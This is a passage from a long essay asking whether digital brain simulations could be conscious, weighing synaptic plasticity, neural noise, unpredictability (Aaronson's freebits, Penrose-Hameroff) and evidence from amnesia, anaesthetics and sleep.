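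Intensive care raises a harder question for the theory. Doctors sometimes keep a patient awake while machines do the work of her heart, lungs and kidneys. Her brain then controls much less of her body, yet she still has experiences. Seth could say that her brain still predicts her body's condition, or that her cells still keep themselves alive. These replies have different implications for machines, which could make predictions about a body without having living cells.

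Campero and colleagues put Seth's objection at degree 2. They give only degree 1 to enactivists such as Evan Thompson, who hold that consciousness arises from the way living things produce and maintain themselves. That rating seems low for a view on which only living things are conscious, but it makes sense if the view leaves open whether a machine could be alive.

### The same role, a different mechanism

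Ned Block returned to these questions in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, something is fragile if it breaks when struck. Glass and dry biscuits are both fragile, but different kinds of bonds break in each.

Plasticity has a role and a realizer too. In long-term potentiation, the role is that a connection strengthens after both neurons have been active together, and the realizer is the flow of calcium, the enzyme CaMKII and the extra AMPA receptors. A program that increases a weight copies the role but leaves out the realizer. Block suggests that consciousness may need biological mechanisms below the level of computation, and functionalists have not shown otherwise. If he is right, a simulation could model every change at every synapse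 and still lack something consciousness needs.

Sophisticated machines are good candidates for consciousness if roles matter most, but simple animals are better candidates if realizers matter most, because they share people's biology even though they calculate much less.

Functionalists can answer with Chalmers's argument about switching between neurons and chips. If Block's suggestion were right, changing only the mechanism could change a person's experience without her noticing. This makes his suggestion less plausible but does not refute it, since he can accept that people might fail to notice. It remains possible but unproven. If somebody showed that one of these biological mechanisms was necessary for experience, the objection would reach degree 3 on Campero and colleagues' scale.

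Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) come closer to the objector's picture of the brain. Chandaria and colleagues describe their view, which is called biological computationalism. Engineers design computers so that each level works independently of the details below it, which lets programmers ignore individual transistors. In Milinkovic and Aru's view, brains don't have this separation. Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into a cell, affect whole neurons and the rhythms of the entire brain, and these affect the ion channels in turn. The need to save energy ties the levels together. Brains also combine discrete pulses with continuously varying quantities, such as electric fields.

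Milinkovic and Aru conclude that the brain's physical organisation constitutes its algorithm rather than merely carrying it out. Changing connections are one good example among many, because activity alters a synapse, which then affects the activity. A model that updated its weights but left out everything else would still separate levels that are not separate in a brain.

A functionalist would propose a more detailed simulation, with ion channels and electric fields as well as synapses. Whether this is enough depends on a question that Campero and colleagues raise about analog processing in general: whether continuous processes matter in themselves or are just the brain's way of performing a function that a digital computer could also perform. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that no digital computer can calculate the solutions of certain differential equations, but it is not yet known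 whether brains rely on anything like this. Campero and colleagues give degree 3 to the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, and note that the claim still allows for the possibility of consciousness in analog, brain-like hardware.

The philosopher Rosa Cao uses plasticity more directly, to criticize thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips. As Campero and colleagues explain, she argues that a replacement chip would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that depended on its history and varied across its surface. It would also have to modify itself constantly, changing its own connectivity. She doubts that the laws of nature allow anything made of very different material to do all this. Her objection is a problem for arguments that rely on replacement chips, but less of a problem for a computer simulation, which can calculate these effects without producing them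 chemically. Campero and colleagues classify her objection as degree 2.

### Mortal computation

Hinton's idea of mortal computation, which Hoel mentions, comes from a 2022 discussion of hardware whose components vary in ways nobody has measured. For example, the true strength of a connection might be its setting multiplied by a factor that differs from chip to chip, such as 0.5 on one chip and 2 on another. If the task needs a strength of 1, the first chip will learn a setting of 2. Copying this setting to the second chip would produce a strength of 4 instead of 1. What the first chip has learned therefore works only on that chip, and in Hinton's words "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because any suitable computer can run a copy.

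Johannes Kleiner, who wrote *Falsification and consciousness* with Hoel, argues that functionalists should expect consciousness to be mortal. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, defines an immortal computation as a combination of basic operations from some standard set, such as the instructions a processor can follow. Any system that performs the computation must therefore be able to perform those operations. His argument then runs as follows:

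1. If functionalism is true, there is some computation that every system in pain performs.
2. Some animals feel pain, but nobody could program them, because they cannot follow a processor's instructions.
3. If the computation were a program, these animals would have to follow such instructions, so it is not a program.
4. A program can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and all immortal computations are of this kind, so the computation must be mortal.

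The third step depends on what counts as the same computation. Kitchen scales can show which of two bags is heavier, and a program can do the same by comparing two numbers. The scales cannot follow a processor's instructions, so by Kleiner's reasoning they must perform a different computation. That is sensible if the method is part of the computation. A functionalist who describes the comparison more abstractly will say that the scales and the program both perform it, and that an animal nobody could program might likewise share a computation with a computer.

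Kleiner also leaves a gap in his argument by allowing that immortal hardware might be able to realise a mortal computation. Whether it can depends largely on what makes the computation mortal. If the only obstacle is that nobody knows the chip's quirks, an engineer could measure them and include them in a simulation, but if the computation uses physical properties that no Turing machine could capture, a simulation would leave something out.

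In Hinton's example, plasticity fits what a system has learned to one particular piece of hardware. If the connections then stopped changing, the computation would be just as mortal, because what the system had learned would still depend on that hardware. A simulation on an ordinary computer is immortal even if its weights keep changing, because someone can save them and load them into another machine.

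### Hardware that rewires itself

A physical device could separate these views from the original objection. Suppose engineers built a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron and joined the circuits with memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. The connections would strengthen or weaken with use, and junctions between tiny wires could form and dissolve to imitate the growth and loss of synapses. The chip's plasticity would then involve physical changes to its connections, not only changes to numbers in a computer's memory.

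Not all existing brain-inspired chips meet this description. Intel's Loihi 2, which ran the simulated fly, stores its weights as digital numbers, and each of its cores updates many model neurons in turn.

If experience depends on changing connections, then locking every connection at its present strength while the chip is running should affect any experience the chip has.

| View | Could the self-rewiring chip be conscious? | Would locking its connections matter? |
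|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Yes, if its parts are integrated enough | No, the experience depends on the connections as they are |
| Searle's causal powers | Only if it has the relevant powers of a brain | Nothing in the view suggests so |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not without something like a living body to regulate | Only if regulation suffered |
| Block's realizers | Perhaps not, since memristors work differently from synapses | Only if the mechanism of change is one that consciousness needs |
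| Biological computationalism | Only if its other processes were as closely coupled as a brain's | Probably, because activity could no longer alter structure |
| Mortal computation | It could meet Kleiner's condition, if what it learned worked on no other chip | No, what it had learned would still work only on that chip |

Only biological computationalism gives much reason to object to fixed wiring in itself, and even on that view plasticity is one kind of coupling among many. Milinkovic and Aru do not say how much coupling a system could lose before it stopped being conscious. A living brain whose synapses briefly stopped changing would still have its ion channels, electric fields and metabolism, so their view does not imply that its experience would end.

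## Does it matter whether a brain can be predicted?

A digital simulation can be unpredictable in some of the word's senses, of which there are at least four. This matters because the original objection is that real neurons change their connections in ways nobody can predict. Even apart from changing connections, predictability seems to count against experience, because if somebody could work out everything a thing will ever do, it seems like clockwork, and few people believe that clockwork feels anything.

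### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

A process is random if chance helps determine what happens next. An atom of carbon-14 has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, and according to standard quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom determines when it will decay.

A chaotic process need not involve chance. It is hard to predict because small differences in its starting state grow. Suppose two copies of a system start a millionth of a unit apart and the gap doubles at every step. After 10 steps the gap is about a thousandth of a unit, and after 20 it is about one unit. To forecast 10 steps further ahead, an observer has to measure the starting point about a thousand times more precisely.

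Other processes have exact rules and a known starting point but no obvious shortcut to the result. One such process starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and the straightforward way to find that out is to work through all 111. Many brain simulations are probably like this too.

A system can also be impossible to measure well enough to copy. An observer who knows all the rules and can calculate without limit might still be unable to copy it, because measuring its exact state would disturb it.

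| Meaning of "unpredictable" | Can a digital simulation be like this? |
|---|---|
| Random | Only if it gets numbers from a physical source of chance |
| Chaotic | Yes, though the same starting numbers always give the same result |
| Impossible to foresee without running the process | Yes |
| Impossible to measure well enough to copy | No, because anyone with access to its memory can copy every number in it |

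An objector who means chaos or the lack of a shortcut has therefore not identified a difference between a brain and a simulation. The other two kinds of unpredictability could be a relevant difference if brains have them and they matter to experience.

### How noisy are neurons?

Transmitter release is the most familiar example of apparent chance in the brain. The equations for short-term plasticity give the average amount a pulse releases, but at a single release site a pulse often releases nothing. In 1994 Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported that more than half of the pulses arriving at individual synapses in the hippocampus produced no response.

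Much of this unreliability evens out across a whole neuron. If 1,000 synapses each pass on a pulse with a probability of 0.3, about 300 will succeed, and the total will be between 285 and 315 roughly two times in three. Laboratory conditions may also make synapses less reliable than they normally are. *Where's the Noise?* (Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments suggesting that synapses become almost deterministic under realistic conditions.

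Small disturbances can still spread. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that responds to its whiskers and found that one extra pulse in a neuron leads to about 28 extra pulses in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra pulses at the next stage and nearly 22,000 at the one after. This growth would soon cause a seizure, so something, presumably inhibition, must limit the total. But the pattern of firing can move further and further from what it would have been without the extra pulse.

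London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of the stimulus. This variation is large, since a typical resting neuron's voltage has to rise by only about 15 millivolts for it to fire. They call the variation pure noise that carries no information, and conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, not on exactly when. If they are right, the brain makes little use of the least predictable feature of the cortex's activity, which makes it harder to argue that experience depends on that feature.

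Other evidence suggests that the cortex can be much more regular. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the pulses came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of pulses per touch often varied as little as it could. Some variation is unavoidable, since a neuron that averages half a pulse per touch has to fire on some touches and not on others. Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, also explain the patterns of variation in the cortex by stable activity, without chaos.

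Even so, a single neuron can affect what an animal does. Rodents can detect electrical stimulation of one cell in the whisker area, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, although that stimulation produces a rapid series of pulses, not just one.

None of these experiments shows that the variation starts with chance. Amplification works just as well on a tiny difference that has an ordinary cause, such as a slightly earlier heartbeat. Hartmann and colleagues tested how much apparent noise a network could produce with no chance inside it. Their model had 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, each of which was either on or off and fired whenever its input exceeded a threshold. For 50,000 steps the connections between excitatory neurons changed by an exact rule:

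change in weight from j to i = 0.001 × (1 if i fired just after j, −1 if i fired just before j)

If both happened, the two changes cancelled out. Other rules kept each neuron's total connection strength roughly constant and adjusted its threshold so that it fired about a tenth of the time. The only randomness during a run came from the choice of stimuli.

The neurons nevertheless fired as irregularly as many neurons in the cortex. When a stimulus arrived, their activity became less variable, as it does in real brains. After the network had learned two stimuli, Hartmann and colleagues presented it with mixtures of the two. The network sometimes responded as if to one and sometimes as if to the other, and its activity before each mixture helped predict which. An experimenter who could not see the network's full state would have called much of this variation noise. When Hartmann and colleagues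 added real noise, enough to disturb up to a tenth of the activity, the results hardly changed.

The model is very simple, and its firing was less variable than in many recordings from the cortex. It still shows that irregular firing is weak evidence of chance, though not that brains are deterministic.

Hartmann and colleagues' network also separates unpredictability from plasticity. While it was learning, it rewired itself by a rule that anyone could have followed in advance. The researchers then switched off the changes to its connections before testing it, and its firing was still irregular, though its thresholds went on adjusting. *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain* (Webb, Rolls and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated decision-making network in which the nearly random timing of pulses affects how soon the network leaves its undecided state, even if no synapse changes. Real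 brains probably combine plasticity with some chance, including in the turnover of spines, but neither requires the other.

### The same noise from two sources

Suppose engineers build two simulations of the same woman's brain. In both, each pulse that reaches a synapse has a 5 in 16 chance of releasing transmitter. One simulation gets its chances from a Geiger counter beside a lump of radioactive material. The other uses a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random. A very small generator could work like this:

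next number = the remainder when (5 × last number + 3) is divided by 16

The starting number is called the seed. With a seed of 7, the generator produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and 7, then repeats. A synapse that releases transmitter whenever the number is below 5 will do so on the second pulse and not again until the eleventh. Practical generators use much larger numbers and take so long to repeat that their output passes ordinary statistical tests for randomness.

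The two simulations therefore respond to pain, recognise faces and hesitate over decisions with the same probabilities. Only the simulation with the seed can be predicted, and only by someone who knows the seed. Suppose the simulated woman has a headache, and the engineers keep the seed in a sealed envelope in another room. An engineer who opens the envelope can work out what the woman will say next, but it is very hard to believe that opening it could remove her headache.

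Someone could object that experience depends on whether the outcome is already settled, regardless of who knows it. To examine this objection, the engineers could record every number from the Geiger counter on Monday and feed the list into a new run of the simulation on Tuesday, with the same starting state and inputs. Unlike in a replay, the neurons would still cause one another to fire. The list would only determine which synapses release transmitter, as the Geiger counter did the day before. Every pulse would be the same on both days, and the only difference would be that on Tuesday the real chance events that produced the numbers were in the past. If that difference removed the experience, experience would depend on when an atom decayed, even though the atom's effect on the brain was the same.

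Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, makes a similar swap to show that ordinary randomness does not help explain free will. If a robot gets its random numbers from nuclear decay, an engineer can substitute a good pseudo-random generator. The robot is then deterministic, and nobody notices any change.

Few theories of consciousness treat the source of noise as important. For functionalists, chance matters only because it affects how likely each state is to follow another, and both sources produce the same likelihoods. Under integrated information theory, noise if anything counts against a system, because it makes the system's connections less reliable. Hoel leaves random changes out of his definition of learning. Someone who thinks, like Searle, that experience depends on the brain's own causal powers could claim that true randomness is one of them, but would need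 a reason to choose it over the brain's many other features.

Noise can be useful. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* describes a brain-inspired chip that learned to play a version of the video game Pong. The electrical noise in its circuits made it try different moves, so it could learn which ones worked. A software version without noise never played better than chance. When the researchers added noise to the software, it learned too, and faster than the chip. A simulation that leaves out all noise may therefore behave unlike a brain, but adding noise in software can fix this without a physical source of randomness.

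The neuroscientist Peter Tse links chance and changing connections more closely than most. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, he describes neurons as testing their inputs against criteria. These criteria depend partly on the strengths of the neurons' synapses, and the brain can reset them from moment to moment. Someone asked to imagine a woman politician might think of Margaret Thatcher. Tse says that if the universe were "rewound" to the moment when the brain set that criterion, the person might think of Angela Merkel instead. The result has to be a woman politician, but which one depends partly on chance.

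The two parts of this account are easy to separate. A deterministic program can reset its criteria, and a program with a pseudo-random generator would come up with Merkel instead of Thatcher with a different seed. Tse could insist that the choice is open only if physical chance makes it, but he is explaining how people can act freely. He gives no reason to think that someone's mental image of Thatcher would feel different, or like nothing at all, if a formula had selected it.

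### Aaronson on events without probabilities

Aaronson, who also criticised integrated information theory, makes the most careful case for taking unpredictability seriously. Because ordinary randomness can be replaced so easily, he looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian freedom. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can put a probability on from uncertainty that they cannot. Nobody knows when a carbon-14 atom will decay, but physicists can give exact odds, so its decay is a risk in Knight's sense and not an uncertainty.

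Aaronson looks for room for this in the starting state of a physical system, because quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities once that state is known. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a blend of 0 and 1. Aaronson imagines that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe in states to which nobody could assign even probabilities. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* explains that a freebit that struck a brain cell might slightly alter its signals, and chaotic activity in the brain could then amplify the change. The amplification that London and colleagues measured makes this last step more believable, but it isn't evidence that freebits exist.

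Nobody could get round the problem by copying the freebit and testing the copy, because of the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a device copies 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum mechanics then requires it to turn a blend, a·0 + b·1, into:

a·00 + b·11

But two separate qubits that were each in the original blend would be in the state:

a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11

The two results differ unless a or b is zero, so no device can copy every blend. Measuring the qubit doesn't help, because a measurement gives only 0 or 1 and destroys the blend.

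Aaronson's idea bears most directly on simulated brains when we consider copying. Anyone with access to a digital simulation of a woman could save it, run it twice from the same moment, or predict its answer to a question by asking a duplicate first. This raises familiar puzzles, such as whether the woman herself would have travelled or died if a machine scanned her, destroyed her body and built an exact copy on Mars. If the details that make her who she is include freebits, nobody could make an exact copy of her while the original survived, and many of these puzzles would arise only for simulations.

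One strong objection Aaronson considers is that the weather is also chaotic, so freebits could make it unpredictable in the same way, yet nobody thinks it is free. He answers that this kind of unpredictability may be necessary for freedom but not sufficient. In another objection, an intelligent program gets its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's brain amplifies freebits, the combined system is as unpredictable as a person, but it seems absurd that adding a gerbil could make the program free. The natural reply, which is roughly Aaronson's, is that an engineer could replace the gerbil with an ordinary source of noise without changing the program. Whether the same is true of a brain depends on whether it has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a level of description, perhaps the pulses and synaptic strengths, that somebody could copy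 and that contains everything important about the person. Smaller events would then contribute only replaceable noise.

Whether a brain can be predicted is a question for experiments, and the answer could refute the freebit picture. If neuroscientists could scan a brain without destroying it and predict its owner's choices with well-calibrated probabilities, freebits would have no role. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* notes that a computer could predict most of a person's decisions if quantum effects in the brain are weak.

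Aaronson argues that physics has not settled whether people can be predicted or copied, and that the question deserves attention. He explores the idea that freebits exist and affect brains, but says he remains sceptical of it. He writes mainly about freedom rather than experience, though in a 2014 talk he speculated that consciousness might require processes that nobody could reverse or copy.

The weakest part of any argument that uses his picture against simulations is the step from claims about freedom to claims about experience. Suppose physicists proved that a machine could copy a person's brain in every detail that matters. People would have new reasons to worry about who owned the machine, and perhaps about what makes them the same person from day to day, but no reason to conclude that they had never felt pain.

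An objection that relied on freebits would also no longer be about plasticity. A freebit could affect an ion channel in a neuron whose synapses never changed. And a brain could keep rewiring itself and still be easy to copy, if a scanner could follow exactly how its synapses strengthened and weakened.

### Penrose and Hameroff on non-computable processes

The physicist Roger Penrose makes a bolder claim than Aaronson. He thinks conscious understanding involves processes that no computer could calculate. Being impossible to compute differs from all four kinds of unpredictability, because a process could follow an exact law, with no chance in it, and still be impossible to compute. Adding random numbers to a simulation would therefore not supply what Penrose thinks it lacks.

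Penrose's argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns any set of rules, F, that a computer could follow to prove statements of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this". If F is consistent, G is true but F cannot prove it. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician cannot just be following F. The same reasoning applies to any other such set of rules, so he concludes that human understanding is not computation.

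However, nobody can tell that G is true without knowing that F is consistent. Mathematicians know this for some simple systems, but an F that described all of a human brain's reasoning would be enormously complicated, and people contradict themselves often enough to make its consistency doubtful. A computer can also prove that if F is consistent then G is true, and a person may not be able to prove more than that. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes from a debate with Penrose, Aaronson says that comparing people with computers is unfair unless computers are also allowed to make mistakes.

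Penrose needs new physics, because an ordinary computer can in principle calculate whatever a quantum computer can, however slowly. He proposes that gravity limits how long an object can remain in a blend of two arrangements. The blend collapses into one of them after a time of about:

τ = ħ / E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. Heavier objects have a larger E and collapse sooner. Penrose suggests that the outcome of a collapse is not computable. In the 1990s, he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, protein tubes that help shape cells and move materials inside them. On their theory, each coordinated collapse is a moment of experience.

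They have often used 25 milliseconds as the length of a moment of experience. That would require E to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules and the blend to last 25 milliseconds in a warm, wet brain. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that surrounding molecules would destroy it within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated that it could last up to a tenth of a millisecond, which is still only 1/250 of the time needed. They suggested that structures around the microtubules might protect the blend for longer.

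In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, Aaronson agreed that it was fair to criticize the theory for depending on results in quantum gravity that don't exist. He also agreed that even if a brain could do something non-computable, it is not clear what this would have to do with consciousness. The connection would remain unclear even if the physics turned out well. Feeling a toothache doesn't seem to require any remarkable ability, such as solving a problem that no computer could solve.

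In 2021, Sandro Donadi and colleagues used a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy to look for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce. They found no sign of it and ruled that version out. The following year, some of the same researchers concluded that a theory of consciousness based on that version was highly implausible. Penrose does not accept that collapse must produce radiation, so the experiment does not rule out his own version, but without radiation to look for, his version is harder to test.

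A 2024 experiment with rats was more encouraging for Hameroff. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that the gas may act partly on microtubules. But microtubules do many ordinary jobs in neurons, and Wiest's group did not look for quantum blends or for anything non-computable.

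If Penrose and Hameroff were right, no digital simulation of a brain would be conscious, so the objector's conclusion would be true. But this would have little to do with fixed wiring, since a program with changing weights is just as computable as one with fixed weights. The collapses in their theory happen inside neurons, and the theory doesn't require the synapses between neurons to change during an experience.

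## Must connections change during an experience? Evidence from amnesia, drugs, sleep and anaesthesia

Suppose a woman is watching a red bus go past when, for a fifth of a second, her brain's connections stop changing. No synapse forms, disappears, strengthens or weakens, and even the facilitation and depression that normally follow each pulse stop. Her neurons keep firing exactly as they would have otherwise. Someone who thinks connections must change during an experience has to say that she briefly stops seeing the bus.

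The example needs some extra setup, because short-term plasticity affects firing well within a fifth of a second. A synapse that would have released 75% of its transmitter on one pulse and 22% on the next would release the same amount both times if it could not change. The experimenters would have to correct for this with tiny currents calculated in advance. They could not use a device that adjusted the currents to her recent activity, because the device would replace the plasticity they had stopped.

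If consciousness requires only past learning, she keeps seeing the bus, since her connections still hold what she has learned. If it requires the ability to change, the answer depends on whether she still has that ability while it is briefly blocked, as a pianist still has her skill while her hands are tied.

Hoel's argument, by contrast, requires learning at every moment of an experience. He considers one exception, a theory that relies on learning at some times and on something else at others, but he regards this as two theories and thinks the one that relies on something else would fail.

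Asking the woman afterwards would not settle whether she saw the bus the whole time. Since her neurons fired as usual, she would say she did, even if she didn't. If her connections stopped changing for longer, such as ten minutes, she might keep no memory of those minutes and later call them blank, even if she had seen everything.

Real studies often have this second problem. Someone who describes a dream after waking must have kept some trace of it, so later reports miss any experience that left none. The most useful evidence comes from people who describe an experience while they are having it but cannot form a lasting memory of it.

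### Conscious without lasting memories

Henry Molaison, known in scientific papers as H.M. during his lifetime, had severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to treat it by removing parts of both of Molaison's medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less severe, but he formed almost no new memories of events in the remaining 55 years of his life. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds.

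He still held conversations, made jokes and did crosswords. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that tests after the operation found no loss of perception, reasoning or abstract thinking. In later studies, other patients with damage to the same region did as well as people of the same age and IQ at recalling three-letter words after delays of up to 12 seconds.

The British musician Clive Wearing has an even more severe amnesia, which began in 1985 when a herpes virus infected his brain. His memory of an event lasts between 7 and 30 seconds. He can still play complex piano pieces, read music at sight and conduct a choir. At 8:31 one morning, he wrote in his diary that he was now really awake for the first time. He wrote much the same at 9:06 and 9:34, and he usually crossed out the earlier entries.

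Wearing's diary doesn't establish that he was unconscious between entries, because his statements contradict one another. At 8:31 he wrote that he was awake, but by 9:06 he believed that he had not been. In a 2005 documentary, he said that his illness had been exactly like death, without thoughts or dreams. The 8:31 entry is better evidence about that moment than his later statements, because he wrote it at the time.

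Other patients have described the same feeling. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes two men and a woman, aged 45 to 54, whose immune systems had inflamed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. During interviews with doctors, all three sometimes felt that they had only just become conscious. One of the men, who forgot things within seconds or minutes, compared it to waking from "a three-minute nap". Both men found the feeling strange, but the woman, like Wearing, did not seem to question it.

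Servais and colleagues stress that the patients were awake and responsive and could describe their experiences. They suggest that a severe failure to retain the last few moments may stop the brain from linking one conscious moment to the next. This is plausible, but it rests on three patients and on brief episodes that many people with amnesia never have. If it is right, memory helps make experience feel continuous, but a person can have experiences without that feeling. The linking might not need changing connections, since activity in loops of neurons can also carry the recent past.

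Amnesia removes much less plasticity than its name suggests. Over three days, Molaison got better at tracing a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror, although the task seemed new to him each day. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues against treating this as pure habit, because he received spoken instructions every time and used them. He also built a mental map of his house by walking around it, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*.

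He even learned some facts. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia*, tested him on people who had become famous after his operation. Given their first names, he supplied the surnames of 12 of 35. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* describes an amateur violist, LSJ, who lost most of her hippocampus to the same kind of infection as Wearing. She practised new pieces and still played them better 14 days later, without realising that she had seen them before.

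These patients' brains therefore kept changing in many places, and short-term plasticity presumably continued throughout. Their cases count strongly against the idea that an experience must leave a lasting memory of itself. They count less against Hoel's suggestion that every experience leaves a trace, because a trace could be an improved skill or a synapse that stays stronger for a few seconds.

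They do raise a difficulty for another of Hoel's claims, that people necessarily rely on continual learning to follow what somebody has just said in a conversation. Molaison could follow a conversation. Ongoing brain activity may have been enough to hold the last few sentences, or he may have held them partly in temporary changes at his synapses. We can't tell which from his case, because both mechanisms could still have worked after his operation.

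### Ketamine and Flohr's prediction

Flohr's theory makes a more definite prediction. He thought that consciousness depends on NMDA receptors helping to form cell assemblies quickly, so blocking enough of these receptors should cause unconsciousness. Ketamine blocks them, and a sufficient dose makes people unresponsive enough for surgery, as he expected, but many of them afterwards report vivid experiences.

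In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave volunteers one of three anaesthetics until they no longer responded. All six people given ketamine later reported dreams, but none of the six given propofol or the six given xenon did. The researchers also sent magnetic pulses into the brain and measured its electrical response. As *General Anesthesia* explains, the response under ketamine was almost as complex as in a waking brain, but far simpler under the other two drugs.

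This result is especially hard for Flohr's theory to explain because xenon also blocks NMDA receptors, according to *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity*. Two drugs that supposedly act on plasticity in the same way had opposite effects on what people reported. Ketamine may also act on other channels in neurons, and *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* notes that the known actions of ketamine and propofol do not seem to fully explain how they alter consciousness.

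*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In experiments with volunteers, 44% to 100% of those given ketamine recalled dreams, compared with 0% to 77% for propofol and 0% to 70% for xenon. Part of this variation comes from when researchers ask, since people recall more if questioned as soon as they wake. In one experiment with a form of ketamine, 25% of participants had also been aware of their surroundings, so some may have been only lightly sedated.

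Flohr could answer that the usual doses leave some NMDA receptors working, and that these are enough for a dream. Ketamine dreams offer him some support, because people often feel that they are floating outside their bodies or that their bodies have changed shape, which might happen if a brain could form only poor representations of itself. But he holds that consciousness disappears when assemblies form too slowly, so to test his theory properly, researchers would have to measure how quickly assemblies form in a dreaming person's brain, which nobody can yet do.

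Ketamine also increases some kinds of plasticity. Dębowska, Więdłocha and colleagues (2023), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation and ketamine*, describe a likely sequence, based mainly on animal experiments. The drug blocks NMDA receptors most readily on neurons that inhibit others. With less inhibition, other neurons release more glutamate, which activates AMPA receptors and starts chemical processes that strengthen synapses. This may explain why small doses relieve depression within a few hours. A ketamine dream that someone remembers must have been stored somehow, so it can't be an example of experience that leaves no trace.

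### Blocking memory in waking brains

Midazolam avoids that difficulty, because people can talk while it is working. Doctors use small doses to calm patients before unpleasant procedures. Patients may answer questions and say that something hurts, then remember none of it an hour later. The drug strengthens inhibition, which makes it harder for neurons to become excited enough for long-term potentiation.

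If researchers had only the later reports, they might conclude that midazolam prevents experience. Studies of dreaming carry the same risk because they rely on what people recall afterwards. In one trial that Sikka and colleagues cite, 10.9% of children given ketamine recalled a dream, compared with 4.4% of those who also received midazolam. That difference could have been due to chance. Among adults, four studies found less recall with drugs of this type, while seven found no clear difference. Even a large difference would not show whether midazolam had stopped people dreaming or stopped them remembering their dreams.

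Animal experiments can block particular steps in plasticity more precisely. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues pumped AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, into rats' brains. It prevented long-term potentiation in the hippocampus, and the rats were slow to learn where a platform lay hidden in a pool of cloudy water. But they could still swim, and they learned to tell two visible platforms apart. Higher doses of drugs like AP5 disturb rats' movement or make them unresponsive, so Flohr could again say that the blocking in Morris's rats was incomplete.

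In 1998, Karl Peter Giese and colleagues provided a fairer test of Flohr's theory by leaving the NMDA receptors alone and interfering with a later step. They changed one amino acid in the enzyme CaMKII in mice so that the enzyme could not stay active once the calcium had gone. Synapses in the CA1 region of the hippocampus then showed no long-term potentiation of the usual kind. The mice learned the hidden-platform task badly, but they were plainly awake. In 2006, Sam Cooke and colleagues found that another part of the hippocampus in these mice could still produce long-term potentiation, so the mutation had not eliminated it throughout the brain.

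Other experiments block protein production. Dębowska and colleagues explain that long-term potentiation has an early stage that lasts 30 to 60 minutes and a late stage that needs new proteins and can last for weeks. In 2000 Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, then injected a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a region important for fear. The rats still froze at the tone a few hours later, but froze much less the next day. They must have noticed the tone and the shock to learn at all, but they got the drug afterwards, so it could not have affected how either felt.

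All these experiments concern lasting changes. The nearest thing to a test of faster ones comes from mice that lack synaptotagmin 7, a calcium-detecting protein in the ends of neurons. Skyler Jackman and colleagues reported in 2016 that several kinds of synapse in these mice had lost facilitation, although the first pulse released as much transmitter as usual. The mice survive and move around normally. If facilitation at those synapses were necessary for any experience, the mice would be unconscious all their lives, which is hard to believe of animals that explore and look for food. But their synapses still undergo other short-term changes, and our only evidence that the mice have experiences is their behaviour.

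### Dreaming with weaker plasticity

Sleep reduces some kinds of lasting plasticity. Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have argued since 2003 that synapses on balance strengthen during waking and weaken during sleep. They and their colleagues found much less of the gene activity and chemical change associated with long-term potentiation in sleeping rats. In 2017 their group measured 6,920 synapses in the cortex of mice and found that the area of contact between neurons was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking.

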